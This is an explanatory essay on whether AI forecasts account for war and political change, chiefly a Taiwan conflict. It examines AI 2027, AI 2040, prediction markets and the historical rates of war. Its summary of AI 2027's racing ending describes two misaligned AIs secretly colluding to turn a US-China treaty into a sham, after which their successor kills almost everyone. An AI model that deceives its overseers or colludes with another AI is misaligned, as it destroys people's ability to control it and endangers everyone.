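# Including war and political change in forecasts of artificial intelligence

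## AI forecasts and how war and politics enter them

An AI forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, or an account of what will happen as it gets there. Researchers, companies, governments and betting sites all produce them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes how most estimates have shifted over the past five years from the middle of the century toward the 2030s or sooner. Forecasters work mostly from technical evidence, such as the growth of computing power and the scores of AI systems on tests. Other people, using other evidence, study wars, blockades and changes of government. But AI development depends on factories in particular countries and on what governments permit, so an AI forecast includes assumptions about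 war and politics even if the forecaster hasn't considered them.

### What the forecasts are about

Most forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. OpenAI's charter uses roughly this definition, which leaves much unspecified, including which tasks count and how much "most" is. Some forecasters use a stricter definition that requires AI to match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. Others define the target by its effects, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

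The choice of milestone can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Both estimates are now old, and the 69-year gap between them is more informative than either. Part of the gap reflects a real difference, since full automation also requires firms to adopt the machines. But Sarma and colleagues also treat it as a sign that the wording of a question strongly affects the answer.

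They distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside one company, when people use it widely, and when it visibly changes the economy or the balance of power. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. War forecasters also have to separate these stages, because a government could react to a system in a single laboratory years before the system affects economic statistics.

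Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. One of the deepest disagreements in the field is over how long it would take to get there from AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom divides the possibilities into minutes or days, months or years, and decades or centuries. The interval matters here because it is the time a rival government would have to notice and respond.

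Compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems, depends on chips, buildings and electricity. This makes it the input to AI progress that a navy can blockade or a government can embargo. Many of the most advanced chips come from TSMC, a manufacturer in Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims as its territory. Both the United States and China depend on these chips, so Taiwan comes up in nearly every discussion of war and AI.

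### Four kinds of forecast

The simplest way to get a forecast is to ask people. Survey researchers ask AI specialists when they expect a milestone, or how likely it is by a given year, and usually report the median. The answers can change quickly. The 2047 figure above was 13 years earlier than the result of a similar survey conducted a year before. Prediction markets and forecasting platforms, such as Manifold and Metaculus, keep questions open continuously, combine the guesses of many forecasters, and reward accuracy through scores or market prices. They need resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding whether a forecast event has happened. Rules that a judge can apply tend to describe something narrower and easier to reach than AGI in the broad sense, which probably makes the platforms' dates earlier. The median date on Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033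 in early 2026.

Surveys and markets give their readers a date, which may already account for war. A market pays out according to what actually happens, so a trader who expects a war that would delay AI should bet on a later date. But the price doesn't show how many traders considered war or what effect they assumed it would have.

In trend and compute models, the modeller projects a measured quantity that has grown steadily and calculates when it will cross a chosen threshold that should correspond to AGI. Because the growth rate and the threshold are both uncertain, the modeller repeats the calculation over a range of values. This produces a timeline forecast, which is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated level of ability.

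The most influential example is the researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, *Biological Anchors*, which used estimates of the human brain's computing capacity as a guide to the threshold and gave a median date around 2050. Later analyses that used newer trends in such models gave dates around 2030. In 2023 Tom Davidson, another researcher, added a feedback loop in which AI systems take over part of AI research and so speed up the development of their successors. Other forecasters extrapolate from AI performance instead. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person would need to do it. It found that the length of task an AI agent completes half the time doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, with signs of a faster pace toward the end.

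The makers of these models have to write down their assumptions, which is an advantage over surveys, but those assumptions are shaky. Estimates of the brain's computing capacity differ by orders of magnitude, and modest changes in them shift the forecast by decades. The method also assumes that past trends will continue. The compute used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, a period in which no war cut off the supply of advanced chips. A curve fitted to those years will therefore keep rising even if a war occurs. To include the effect of a war, a modeller has to add it separately, for example as a 20 percent chance that compute stops growing for two years.

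A scenario is a detailed account of one way the future could go, with or without a probability attached. The best-known recent one is *AI 2027*, published in 2025, which follows a path from current systems to AI that automates its own research. A scenario can show things that a probability distribution leaves out, such as who learns what first and which decision forces the next one. But a single scenario must either include a war or omit it, so it can't represent a 20 percent chance of war within the story, as a probabilistic model can. Readers can easily mistake a story without a war for a prediction of peace, when the writer may only have wanted to keep the plot manageable.

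A scenario can be worth writing even if it is unlikely. Defence planners prepare for plausible and serious contingencies without first agreeing on the odds. Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AGI forecasts the same way, and use a conflict over Taiwan as one of their examples.

In a tabletop exercise, people play governments, companies or AI systems in a structured game and make decisions as events unfold. The exercise produces a record of those decisions and, if the organisers take good notes, of the reasons for them. In exercises held in 2024, the policies that players recommended varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Such findings are useful for understanding officials under pressure. But if four games out of ten end in war, that does not mean the chance of war is 40 percent, because the organisers chose the starting conditions and the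 players knew that nobody would die.

### Two directions of influence

War and politics can change AI development, most plainly by affecting access to chips. According to the Taipei Times (2025), the US intelligence community warned in its 2025 threat assessment that a conflict between China and Taiwan would disrupt American access to semiconductor technology, and expected significant costs for the United States even if it stayed out of the fighting. In peacetime, a government can also tighten controls on chip exports or restrict the training of large models, and its successor can reverse both policies.

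*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post, treats slower AI progress from lost compute as by far the most likely result of a Taiwan war, but it also raises two possibilities other than delay. A government at war might spend heavily on a secret national AI project. Or China might use a blockade to extract concessions, and the United States might loosen its export controls as part of the settlement, which would mainly change who leads in AI.

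AI progress can also affect the chance of war and how governments act. If a government believes that AI will soon give a rival a lasting military advantage, it has a motive for preventive war, an attack made now because the attacker expects to be weaker later. It might choose something short of war, such as sabotaging data centres, or bring its own AI companies under state control. The belief can lead to any of these actions even if the rival's AI never provides that advantage.

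Whether AI causes a war or is only affected by it makes a large difference to a forecaster. An outside war starts for reasons unrelated to AI but may affect AI development. For example, China might invade Taiwan because Xi Jinping wants unification in his lifetime and a Taiwanese election has gone against him, while senior officials in Beijing give AGI little thought. An AI-driven war starts, or starts earlier, because of AI progress or beliefs about it. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese leadership considers blockading or invading Taiwan because the United States has more compute.

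A war with causes unrelated to AI and a war driven by AI could involve the same fleet and destroy the same chip factories, but forecasters need different evidence to estimate the chance of each. For the first, they can consult military balances, diplomatic history and the opinions of China specialists without any view about AI. The chance of an AI-driven war depends on how fast AI advances and who notices, so they need an AI forecast first.

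A war that begins for reasons unrelated to AI can still have some of the consequences of an AI-driven war. For example, leaders who went to war over territory might come to see AGI as decisive partway through, and start attacking data centres and chip factories for that reason.

The case for including war in AI forecasts also depends on timing. When many forecasters expected AI to take off in about 2027, they could reasonably neglect wars unrelated to AI, because there was so little time for one to happen first. As the forum post points out, some of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* have since moved their median dates for superintelligence into the 2030s, and every added year leaves more time for such a war. The case is much weaker for anyone who still expects superintelligence before 2030.

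### Forecasts with and without war

A conditional forecast is a probability that holds only if a stated event happens or does not happen. An all-things-considered forecast is a probability meant to include every event that could change the result, wars among them. Simple arithmetic connects the two. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AGI by 2030 is 60 percent likely if there is no war and 30 percent likely if there is one, and puts the chance of war at 20 percent. The chance of no war is then 80 percent, and the full figure is

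(0.80 × 0.60) + (0.20 × 0.30) = 0.48 + 0.06 = 0.54

or 54 percent. War has taken six points off the forecast. That may look small for an event that halves the chance of AGI, but the war itself is unlikely in this example, and the sum weights it accordingly.

Which figure someone needs depends on what they are deciding. An investor who wants the overall odds should use 54 percent, while a ministry planning for a war needs the 30 percent. If one forecaster publishes 60 percent and another 54 without saying whether they counted war, they seem to disagree about AI, when that may be the only difference between their forecasts. According to *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a model may leave out such shocks, but forecasters should say so and give their own estimate of the shocks if the chances are significant.

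When a war has causes outside AI, the drop from 60 to 30 percent can serve as a rough measure of the damage the war does to AI development. But rapid AI progress makes an AI-driven war likely, so such wars occur disproportionately in futures where AGI was already close. The chance of AGI given such a war could therefore be 50 percent, or even above 60, although the war itself set the work back. The sum is still correct if its inputs are true conditional probabilities, but the difference between them no longer measures the war's effect.

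Forecasters also need a basis for the 20 percent figure. They can start with a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past, for example the number of great-power wars (direct fighting between the armed forces of major powers, such as the United States and China) per century. To spread the risk across years, they use a hazard rate, which is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before.

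### Why the question is live

The Chinese military's readiness goal for 2027 falls within the period when many forecasters expect rapid AI progress. The Pentagon's annual summary, reprinted in Small Wars Journal's *Report to Congress on Military and Security Developments* (2025), describes the goal as the ability to win a war over Taiwan by the end of that year. The goal does not imply a decision to invade, and China has never publicly confirmed it. In March 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026), US intelligence agencies judged that China had no plan to invade in 2027 and no fixed timeline for unification. By October, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), US officials thought an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely, partly because an anti-corruption campaign had delayed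 the military's preparations and partly because Beijing wanted to see the result of Taiwan's 2028 election. They also thought China might turn more to force from 2028 onward if the island's ruling party won again. This is only partly reassuring for an AI forecaster, because a war in 2028 or later would fall closer to the years in which the central estimates place AGI.

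## How published AI forecasts have treated war and politics

*AI 2027*, probably the most widely read AI scenario, has governments consider war at several points, but a reader cannot tell how likely its writers thought a war was. Other forecasts also leave this unclear, in different ways. To find out whether a forecast already allows for a Taiwan war, a reader has to check its story, if it has one, the conditions attached to its predicted date, and any adjustment the forecaster made at the end.

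### The story in *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its writers aimed to predict accurately rather than to give advice. *AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, up to October 2027, when the story splits into two endings.

Most of the geopolitics in the story starts from China's shortage of chips. By the middle of 2026, export controls have left China with about 12 percent of the world's AI-relevant compute, and DeepCent is about six months behind. The General Secretary responds by starting to nationalise Chinese AI research. Companies have to share what they know, and over the following year the best researchers join a single group under DeepCent. Some Party members want to go further and discuss blockading Taiwan, or fully invading it,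 to cancel the West's advantage in chips. Chinese intelligence agencies also plan to steal the weights of OpenBrain's model, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. The agencies may get only one chance, so the leadership has to choose between stealing the current model and waiting for a better one that OpenBrain may guard more closely.

China's leadership waits until February 2027, when its agents steal Agent-2, a model that can triple the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic research. The American president authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation. The attacks do little immediate damage, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan. By August the White House has asked the Pentagon for a plan to physically attack Chinese data centres. Hawks in Beijing urge action against Taiwan because TSMC still makes more than 80 percent of America's AI chips. China also approaches American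 diplomats about an arms control treaty, without success.

In the ending where OpenBrain keeps racing, the General Secretary offers unprecedented concessions in November 2027 in exchange for a treaty to pause AI development. The president refuses because the United States is winning. Both countries then build new weapons with the help of their AI systems, and in 2029 they agree to stop and to replace both systems with a jointly designed successor. The deal is a sham because the two AIs, which have goals their makers never intended, have really made a compromise with each other. Their successor kills almost everyone in 2030.

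In the other ending, a committee of company and government representatives votes six to four to slow down. The president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to move most of the compute of OpenBrain's American competitors to OpenBrain. This raises its share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 percent. China fears it will never be able to catch up, so it wants a mutual slowdown and considers going to war if it can't get one. Diplomats discuss several options but take no action. In February 2028 the president decides to race after all, reasoning that China may not fight and that the two sides could probably make a deal before a war went nuclear. There is eventually a deal, which the AI Futures Project describes as favourable to the United States. Under it, the Chinese AI, which is also misaligned, gets resources in deep space in return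 for cooperating.

### What the story leaves open

The hostile acts in *AI 2027* are theft and sabotage. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post by someone who worked on the scenario, gives part of the reasoning. It puts hacking among the first AI skills to matter between states, partly because AI systems are improving especially fast at coding. The AI Futures Project also estimates how much the sabotage slows AI development, which is rare in a scenario and gives critics specific numbers to dispute. In the slowdown ending, American cyberattacks and the precautions against them slow DeepCent by about 25 percent at the end of 2027 and by 40 percent two months later.

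The AI Futures Project's summary of the scenario says that a race to superintelligence will end in war, a deal or effective surrender, but gives no odds for the three. A writer who thinks war is 5 percent likely could have written the same story as one who thinks it is 40 percent likely. If the writer picks the most likely next step each time, the story can stay peaceful throughout even when a war at some point is quite probable. In the project's tabletop exercise, which starts from the scenario's position in April 2027, players sometimes invade Taiwan, and in a few cases the fighting escalates to a third world war, according to the project's *About Us* page.

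Nearly all the danger in the story comes from AI. The main exception is a remark, made when China is considering war in December 2027, that it was preparing to invade Taiwan anyway. This territorial motive stays in the background and never starts a conflict by itself. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that AI becomes so important in the scenario that it overrides everything else, until the history of the world is the history of AI. That seems a reasonable explanation for the second half of 2027, when the AI systems do a year of research every week. It's a weaker reason for having no unrelated wars in 2025 and 2026, when AI is still taking some programming jobs and annoying people on social media. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* complains that forecasters neglect outside wars, and this complaint applies mostly to those earlier years.

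The scenario's account of who leads in AI also depends on peace in the Taiwan Strait. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* uses an argument about compute to defend the project's forecast that China stays three to six months behind through 2028. TSMC relies on equipment from the United States and its allies, and since 2022 the United States has barred it from selling advanced chips to China. If a war closed TSMC's factories, American companies would lose their main source of new chips. China would lose less, because in the scenario it already depends on smuggled, older and domestic chips. The United States would still have far more chips than China, so its lead wouldn't disappear immediately, but access to TSMC would no longer widen the gap.

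### From a story to a date

The year in AI 2027's title was the one its writers thought most likely for AGI when they published it, though their median dates were somewhat later. The calculation behind it estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. All the forecasters put 2027 among the most likely years for this. They then adjusted for factors outside the model, which made their medians slightly later. The median of Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, became 2030.

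The risk of war would naturally be part of an adjustment of that kind. But the forecasters made a single combined adjustment, so nobody else can replace their allowance for war with a different one. Someone who thinks a Taiwan war is twice as likely as Lifland does, for example, cannot tell how far to move the forecast date.

At the end of December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new version of its timeline model, credited on its blog to Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead. The project's timeline forecasts are conditional on progress running as fast as is technically feasible. This clearly excludes a future in which governments order a pause, but it is less clear whether it excludes war. A laboratory that has lost its supply of chips may still be going as fast as it can. One reader could therefore count a Taiwan war as breaking the condition, while another could count it as changing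 what is feasible, and they would interpret the same forecast date differently.

The newer model could account for a war through its assumptions about compute growth. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo used the model to update the scenario's timeline. Assuming that progress continued at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, they found that the period from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. When they also allowed for slower growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers, it moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. They don't attribute that slower growth to war, but a forecaster with an estimate of the chips lost in a Taiwan war could enter it as a sharper fall in compute growth and estimate the delay.

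### A recommended future in *AI 2040*

The same team, the AI Futures Project, published a second long scenario, *AI 2040*, on 9 July 2026, and announced it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the United States and China agree to a verified deal that bans runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, rather than in 2030 as it would have without the two governments' intervention.

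These two dates are conditional, one on a deal and the other on no deal, and neither is the team's overall forecast for when superintelligence will arrive. Comparing "2040" with "2027" therefore doesn't show that the team has become 13 years more cautious.

*Introducing Plan A* deliberately assumes that the United States makes only good choices, while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart it when they have reason to. This is a sensible way to write a plan, since a government can only plan its own conduct, but excluding American political failure leaves out some of the most likely ways for a deal to collapse. The deal would have to last through several presidential elections, in conditions that would strain any government. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a slowed-down version in which the economy still roughly doubles every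 year and only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s.

The team does plan for the possibility that the deal fails. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the writers, argues that increasing the supply of compute is good while countries are cooperating, but only if measures are prepared in advance to make arms control over compute easier should the deal break down. Unlike the conflict in *AI 2027*, this breakdown is a contingency that shapes the plan from the beginning, and the writers can prepare for it without thinking it likely. They do give odds at a coarser level, for Plan A and alternatives they call Plans B, C, D and S, according to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?*.

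A commenter on the announcement raised what seems a good objection. The scenario appears to depend on political leaders accepting by 2028 that they are in a race to superintelligence and that AI policy and China policy are the same problem. He doubted that most politicians think this way. He also thought the scenario left out an obvious alternative, in which the government uses its existing legal powers to take over the AI companies, which are unpopular. *AI 2027* includes a partial takeover of this kind.

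### Other forecasts

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) made many of *AI 2027*'s political predictions a year earlier. Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, thought AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. He warned that China would steal the weights of American models, and expected the US government to bring AGI development into a national security project by 2027 or 2028. He also noted that the dates people gave for AGI and for a possible invasion of Taiwan were converging, and thought there was a real chance that the last stage of AGI development would take place during a world war. He didn't estimate the probability of this or change his AGI date because of it.

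Economic models tend to leave war out. In GATE, a model by the research organisation Epoch AI, investment buys compute, compute automates work, and the extra output pays for more investment. GATE has no variable for war, so a user who wants to account for war has to put its effects into the inputs.

Expert panels, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's, and the AGI questions on Metaculus let each forecaster decide how to account for war, so the published medians allow for it by an unknown amount. That amount may be close to zero if most of the participants were thinking about benchmarks.

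A few scenario writers have included a war. In *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, a forum post, China invades Taiwan in late 2026. The Chinese government had always intended to invade, and does so a year or two earlier than planned. American politicians don't want to fight, and engineers at TSMC wreck their own factory to keep it out of Chinese hands. This ends China's hope of short-term dominance in compute and deprives the world of its largest chipmaker. Unlike in *AI 2027*, which is longer and much more elaborate, the war happens, so the writer has to work out what AI development looks like afterwards.

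Institutions have mostly built their scenarios around uncertainties other than war and political change. *Advanced AI possible futures*, by the European think tank CFG, has five core scenarios that differ in how fast AI improves and whether one actor or many control it. *2028 AI leadership*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has two scenarios. In one, democracies hold a commanding lead, and in the other, China is competitive near the frontier. Anthropic says the first is achievable if policymakers act now to tighten controls on compute, so a political decision separates the two futures. Because Anthropic is arguing for that decision, its scenarios are better read as a case for a policy than as an estimate of what governments will do.

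| Forecast | Military and political events | Does AI cause them? | Probability given? | Does the date allow for war? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2027* | Weight theft, sabotage, threats to Taiwan, a US–China deal in each ending; no war | Almost entirely | No | Not the title year; the writers' medians include a general adjustment |
| AI Futures Project, timeline model | Slower growth in compute and labour, with no war specified | Not applicable | Dates only | Unclear: progress runs as fast as technically feasible |
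| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040* | US–China deal, with preparations for its breakdown | Yes | Odds for the broad plans | No: 2030 without a deal, 2040 with one |
| Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness* | Weight theft, a government AGI project, possible world war | Partly | "Real chance" of war, no number | No |
| Epoch AI, GATE | None | Not applicable | No | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel; Metaculus | None specified | Left to the forecaster | Dates only | Yes in principle, by an unknown amount |
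| *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* | China invades Taiwan in late 2026 | Partly: an existing plan brought forward | No | The war is part of the story |

### The political predictions so far

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027* in February 2026. They found that progress on the measures they could quantify was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. They graded only the predictions for 2025, and the scenario's Chinese nationalisation begins in mid-2026, so the result is not evidence for or against its geopolitical predictions. They quoted the passage in which OpenBrain sets out to win an arms race with China, but commented only on how much AI systems help with coding.

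One graded item, the leading company's margin over its competitors, has political consequences. The scenario put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead, while the AI Futures Project judged the real lead among the top American companies to be two months at most. In the story, the White House can control the most advanced AI through its contract with one company. If several companies were roughly level, it would need agreements with all of them, and a foreign intelligence service would have more places to steal from.

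By October 2026, the Chinese AI industry didn't appear to be merging into a single national project, as it does in the story. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counted at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems in June. They released these systems openly or sold them at prices meant to undercut American competitors. This counts against the scenario, though not decisively, because the merger takes about a year in the story and a government could order companies to share their research without announcing it.

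China has put military pressure on Taiwan, but there is little sign that AI is the reason. The Week's *What would happen if China invaded Taiwan?* reports that China held exercises at the end of December 2025 that completely encircled the island and included practice at blockading ports. The older dispute over sovereignty explains those exercises just as well as a struggle over chips would. The US officials who in October considered an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely cited military readiness and Taiwanese elections, not compute. Diplomacy has gone somewhat better than in the story, where Chinese approaches lead nowhere in 2027. The US and China agreed in September 2026 to begin a dialogue on AI, though that is still a long way from a treaty.

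The United States has also been in conflicts that have no counterpart in the scenario. The commenter on *AI 2040* cited its recent war with Iran and intervention in Venezuela to argue that American foreign policy is less neatly organised around competition with China than AI forecasters suppose. Neither was a great-power war, so we can infer little from them about the effects of a war over Taiwan, but they show how much else can happen in a year that the scenario devotes almost entirely to AI.

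AI 2027 sets the theft of Agent-2 and the military moves that follow it in February 2027, so nobody can grade them yet. If AI progress continues at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, counting from publication in April 2025, the equivalent model would arrive in early 2028. The theft should move with it, because the Chinese leadership steals Agent-2 for its capabilities. But the dates of Taiwan's 2028 election and the Chinese military's readiness goal would not change, so a forecaster updating the scenario can't delay every event by the same factor. The slower pace also brings the crisis over AI closer to the years when US officials think China might turn more to force for reasons other than AI.

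## Estimating the chance of a war that does not depend on AI

Adding a possible Taiwan war to an AI forecast requires a chance of war for each year. None of the forecasts described above gives one, so forecasters have to estimate it from war statistics, betting prices and the judgements of officials. Some of these estimates are several times higher than others, partly because they cover different events.

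### Defining the event

A "war over Taiwan" could mean at least five things. In a customs quarantine, the Chinese coast guard stops and inspects ships bound for Taiwan, and Beijing presents this as law enforcement. In a blockade, which is an act of war, the Chinese navy and air force threaten to attack ships and aircraft that try to get through. China could also seize outlying islands such as Kinmen, which is a few kilometres from the mainland and has no advanced chip factories. It last took an island from Taiwan's forces in 1955. In an invasion, Chinese troops land on the main island. Any of these could lead to the fifth, a war between the United States and China, but the United States could stay out even if China invaded.

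Resolution criteria determine which of these events a published probability covers. Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* follows the rules of a Metaculus question, which require at least 1,000 Chinese military personnel to deploy to Taiwan to bring the main island under Beijing's rule. Neither a blockade nor the capture of Kinmen would count. The question might also resolve "no" if Taiwanese and American missiles sank the invasion fleet before it reached Taiwan, even though that would be a great-power war.

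Rules can also be narrow about which kinds of attack count. The Rio Times' *US Strike on Colombia Odds Fall to 15.5%* (2026) describes a contract that pays out if an American drone, missile or air strike hits Colombian soil. A ground raid doesn't count, so the price understates the chance of American military action in general.

The choice of event makes a large difference for Taiwan. In July 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022) gave a 30 percent chance of an invasion before 2030. On a separate question that October, 86 forecasters gave a 40 percent chance of a full blockade before 2030. An invasion would probably come with a blockade, so the two figures can't simply be added. Depending on the overlap, the forecasts imply a 40 to 70 percent chance of at least one of the two events.

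Metaculus forecasters also gave a 13 percent chance that China would control at least half of Taiwan before 2030. Compared with the 30 percent for an invasion, this suggests they expected most invasions to fail or be unfinished by then. Someone forecasting AI who used the 13 percent figure would miss those wars, although a failed invasion could close the chip factories just as a successful one could. The most useful definition for an AI forecast is probably based on chips, such as a military action that stops most of Taiwan's advanced chip exports for at least three months. The forecaster then has to judge how often each of the five events would have that effect.

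### Finding a base rate

Most statistical work on the frequency of war uses data from the Correlates of War project, which lists wars between states since 1816 with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Few very large wars have occurred since 1945. The psychologist Steven Pinker and others attribute this "long peace" to real changes in how states behave. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested whether chance alone could explain it.

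In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), Clauset studied the 95 wars that began between 1823 and 2003. Among the deadliest quarter, 19 began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. To test whether chance could explain the quieter period, he used the data to simulate many histories in which wars start at a constant average rate and their death tolls always come from the same distribution. Similarly quiet periods were not unusual in the simulations. Clauset calculated that the real one would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become a statistically significant trend.

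The danger may still have changed. Large wars are so rare that their underlying rate could have halved in 1945 and there would not yet be enough data to prove it. Clauset also accepts that the proposed causes of the long peace may be real.

In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller measured how often states used force against each other relative to the number of pairs that could plausibly fight, such as neighbours. He did this because the number of countries has grown greatly since 1816, so a simple count of conflicts can mislead. He found no long-term decline in this rate, although it fell after the Cold War. He also found no sign that wars had become less likely to escalate, and estimated a chance of about 2 percent that a new war would be as devastating to its combatants as the First World War. McGuire and Ottinger, in *Formosa*, an essay on the risks of a Taiwan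 invasion, infer from his work that there is no clear upper limit to how bad a war can get.

Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård (2020) reached a more hopeful result from much the same data. They modelled the full range of death tolls, looked for the date at which the distribution was most likely to have changed, and found some evidence of a shift toward less deadly wars around 1950. The dispute is therefore partly about method, and a few more decades of data may not settle it.

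Great-power wars are much rarer. By a rough count, there were nine between 1816 and 1945, or about 7 percent a year, including two border conflicts between Japan and the Soviet Union in the 1930s. In the 81 years since, there has been none or one, depending on whether China counted as a great power when its troops fought Americans in Korea.

Laplace's rule of succession, a common way to handle so few cases, adds one to the number of events and two to the number of years, so an event that has never happened gets a small chance instead of zero. Without Korea, the rule gives 1/83, or 1.2 percent a year, and with Korea it gives 2.4 percent. Over ten years these rates come to about 11 and 22 percent, while the pre-1945 rate comes to 52 percent. Even if we leave Korea out, a true rate as high as 3.6 percent a year would still have had a one-in-twenty chance of producing no great-power war since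 1945.

Applying the same rule to Taiwan, which China has not invaded in the 77 years since 1949, gives a 1.3 percent chance of invasion a year. The obvious objection is that China couldn't have invaded for most of that time. *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military* (Shugart, 2026) lists what has changed, including civilian ferries modified to launch amphibious armoured vehicles, equipment for landing forces without a port, and dozens of hardened air bases. These changes are a good reason to go above 1.3 percent, but we can't work out how far above from the historical record.

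### What markets and officials think

In May 2026 traders on Manifold, who use play money, put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2030 at 32 percent. The price on Polymarket, where traders use real money, implied a 13 percent chance by the end of 2027, according to a July copy of Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?*. In October 2025 the forecast on Metaculus, which scores its forecasters but takes no bets, was 15 percent for the same deadline.

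Real money should make people more careful, but only if enough of them trade. Orrery, a site that tracks market prices, recorded $16,400 of trading in a day on the Taiwan contract and warned against reading much into the contract's latest price move. The price in the Colombian market fell 12.5 points in 24 hours on about $7,500 of trading, with no single reported cause. A forecaster should average the price over several weeks and ignore most daily changes. In play-money markets, a wrong price can last because nobody earns anything spendable by correcting it.

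Another problem is that prices on distant events can overstate the chance of war, because traders give up interest while their money is committed. Suppose a safe savings account pays 4 percent a year. In July 2026, a trader who was certain there would be no invasion would pay at most about 95 cents for a contract that returns a dollar at the end of 2027 if none occurs. The price of the opposite bet would therefore stop falling at about 5 cents, even if nobody expected an invasion. For a market running to the start of 2030, the floor in October 2026 would be about 12 cents. Exchanges can reduce this bias by paying interest on committed money. Prices can also be too low, because someone betting on a war between the United States and China may doubt that the exchange would still be paying out if one began.

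The chance of a war between the two countries also depends on whether the United States would intervene. McGuire and Ottinger report that about 800 forecasters put the chance of an invasion of Taiwan within ten years at 37 percent, and that forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that the United States would intervene in an invasion at 62 percent. Multiplying these gives 23 percent. McGuire's own figures, 25 and 50 percent, give 12.5 percent. These results are close to the 11 to 22 percent that the post-1945 record suggests for a great-power war of any kind. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the Taiwan estimates leave out every other way a great-power war could start.

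Specialists tend to consider the lesser actions easier for China than an invasion. In a survey published in January 2024 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, large majorities of American and Taiwanese experts thought China could carry out a quarantine, but only about a quarter of the Americans, and fewer of the Taiwanese, thought it could carry out an amphibious invasion. The survey is nearly three years old, and China has kept building landing equipment since.

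Intelligence agencies mostly publish judgements about plans and abilities, which a forecaster has to turn into probabilities. Army Times' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026) reports that in March the US agencies found no plan for an invasion in 2027 and described China's progress on the necessary military capabilities as "steady but uneven". According to the Arms Control Association, the agencies also noted in the March report that Chinese officials believe an invasion would carry a high risk of failure. The Washington Times (2026) complained that the report minimised the threat.

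The October report that US officials see an invasion of Taiwan before 2028 as increasingly unlikely relies on four anonymous sources, two of them current officials. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US officials deem Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely before 2028, sources say*, three sources thought Beijing might wait for the result of the 2028 American election, while one official thought Beijing saw little difference between the parties on Taiwan. That official expected 2028 to become "pretty sporty" if Taiwan's ruling party won again.

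In late November, Taiwan's deputy foreign minister, Chen Ming-chi, also pointed to 2028, according to Il Giornale's *Navi da guerra, pontoni d'assalto e lo spettro dell'invasione*. He thought the danger might have been postponed but had not gone away.

Military activity in any one week is a poor guide to the chance of war. Il Giornale reports that Taiwan's national security chief published counts of Chinese government vessels across the western Pacific, which rose from 53 in late October to more than 100 a week later and fell to 55 by 12 November. A forecaster who adjusted the chance of war in proportion to these counts would have roughly doubled it in the first week of November and halved it in the second.

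### How well people forecast wars

Prominent people have been predicting a Taiwan war for years. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* lists some of their predictions. Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, warned in 2021 of an invasion within two years, and in 2023 he again predicted one within two years. Admiral Mike Gilday thought in 2022 that the window for an invasion could open that year or the next. Also in 2022, the scholar Oriana Skylar Mastro was certain that China would use force in some form by 2027, which could mean something far short of an invasion.

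Most of these were warnings that a war could happen, so peace doesn't prove them wrong. An admiral may also name an early date to get people to prepare. But someone who had treated the warnings as forecasts would have been too alarmed since 2021.

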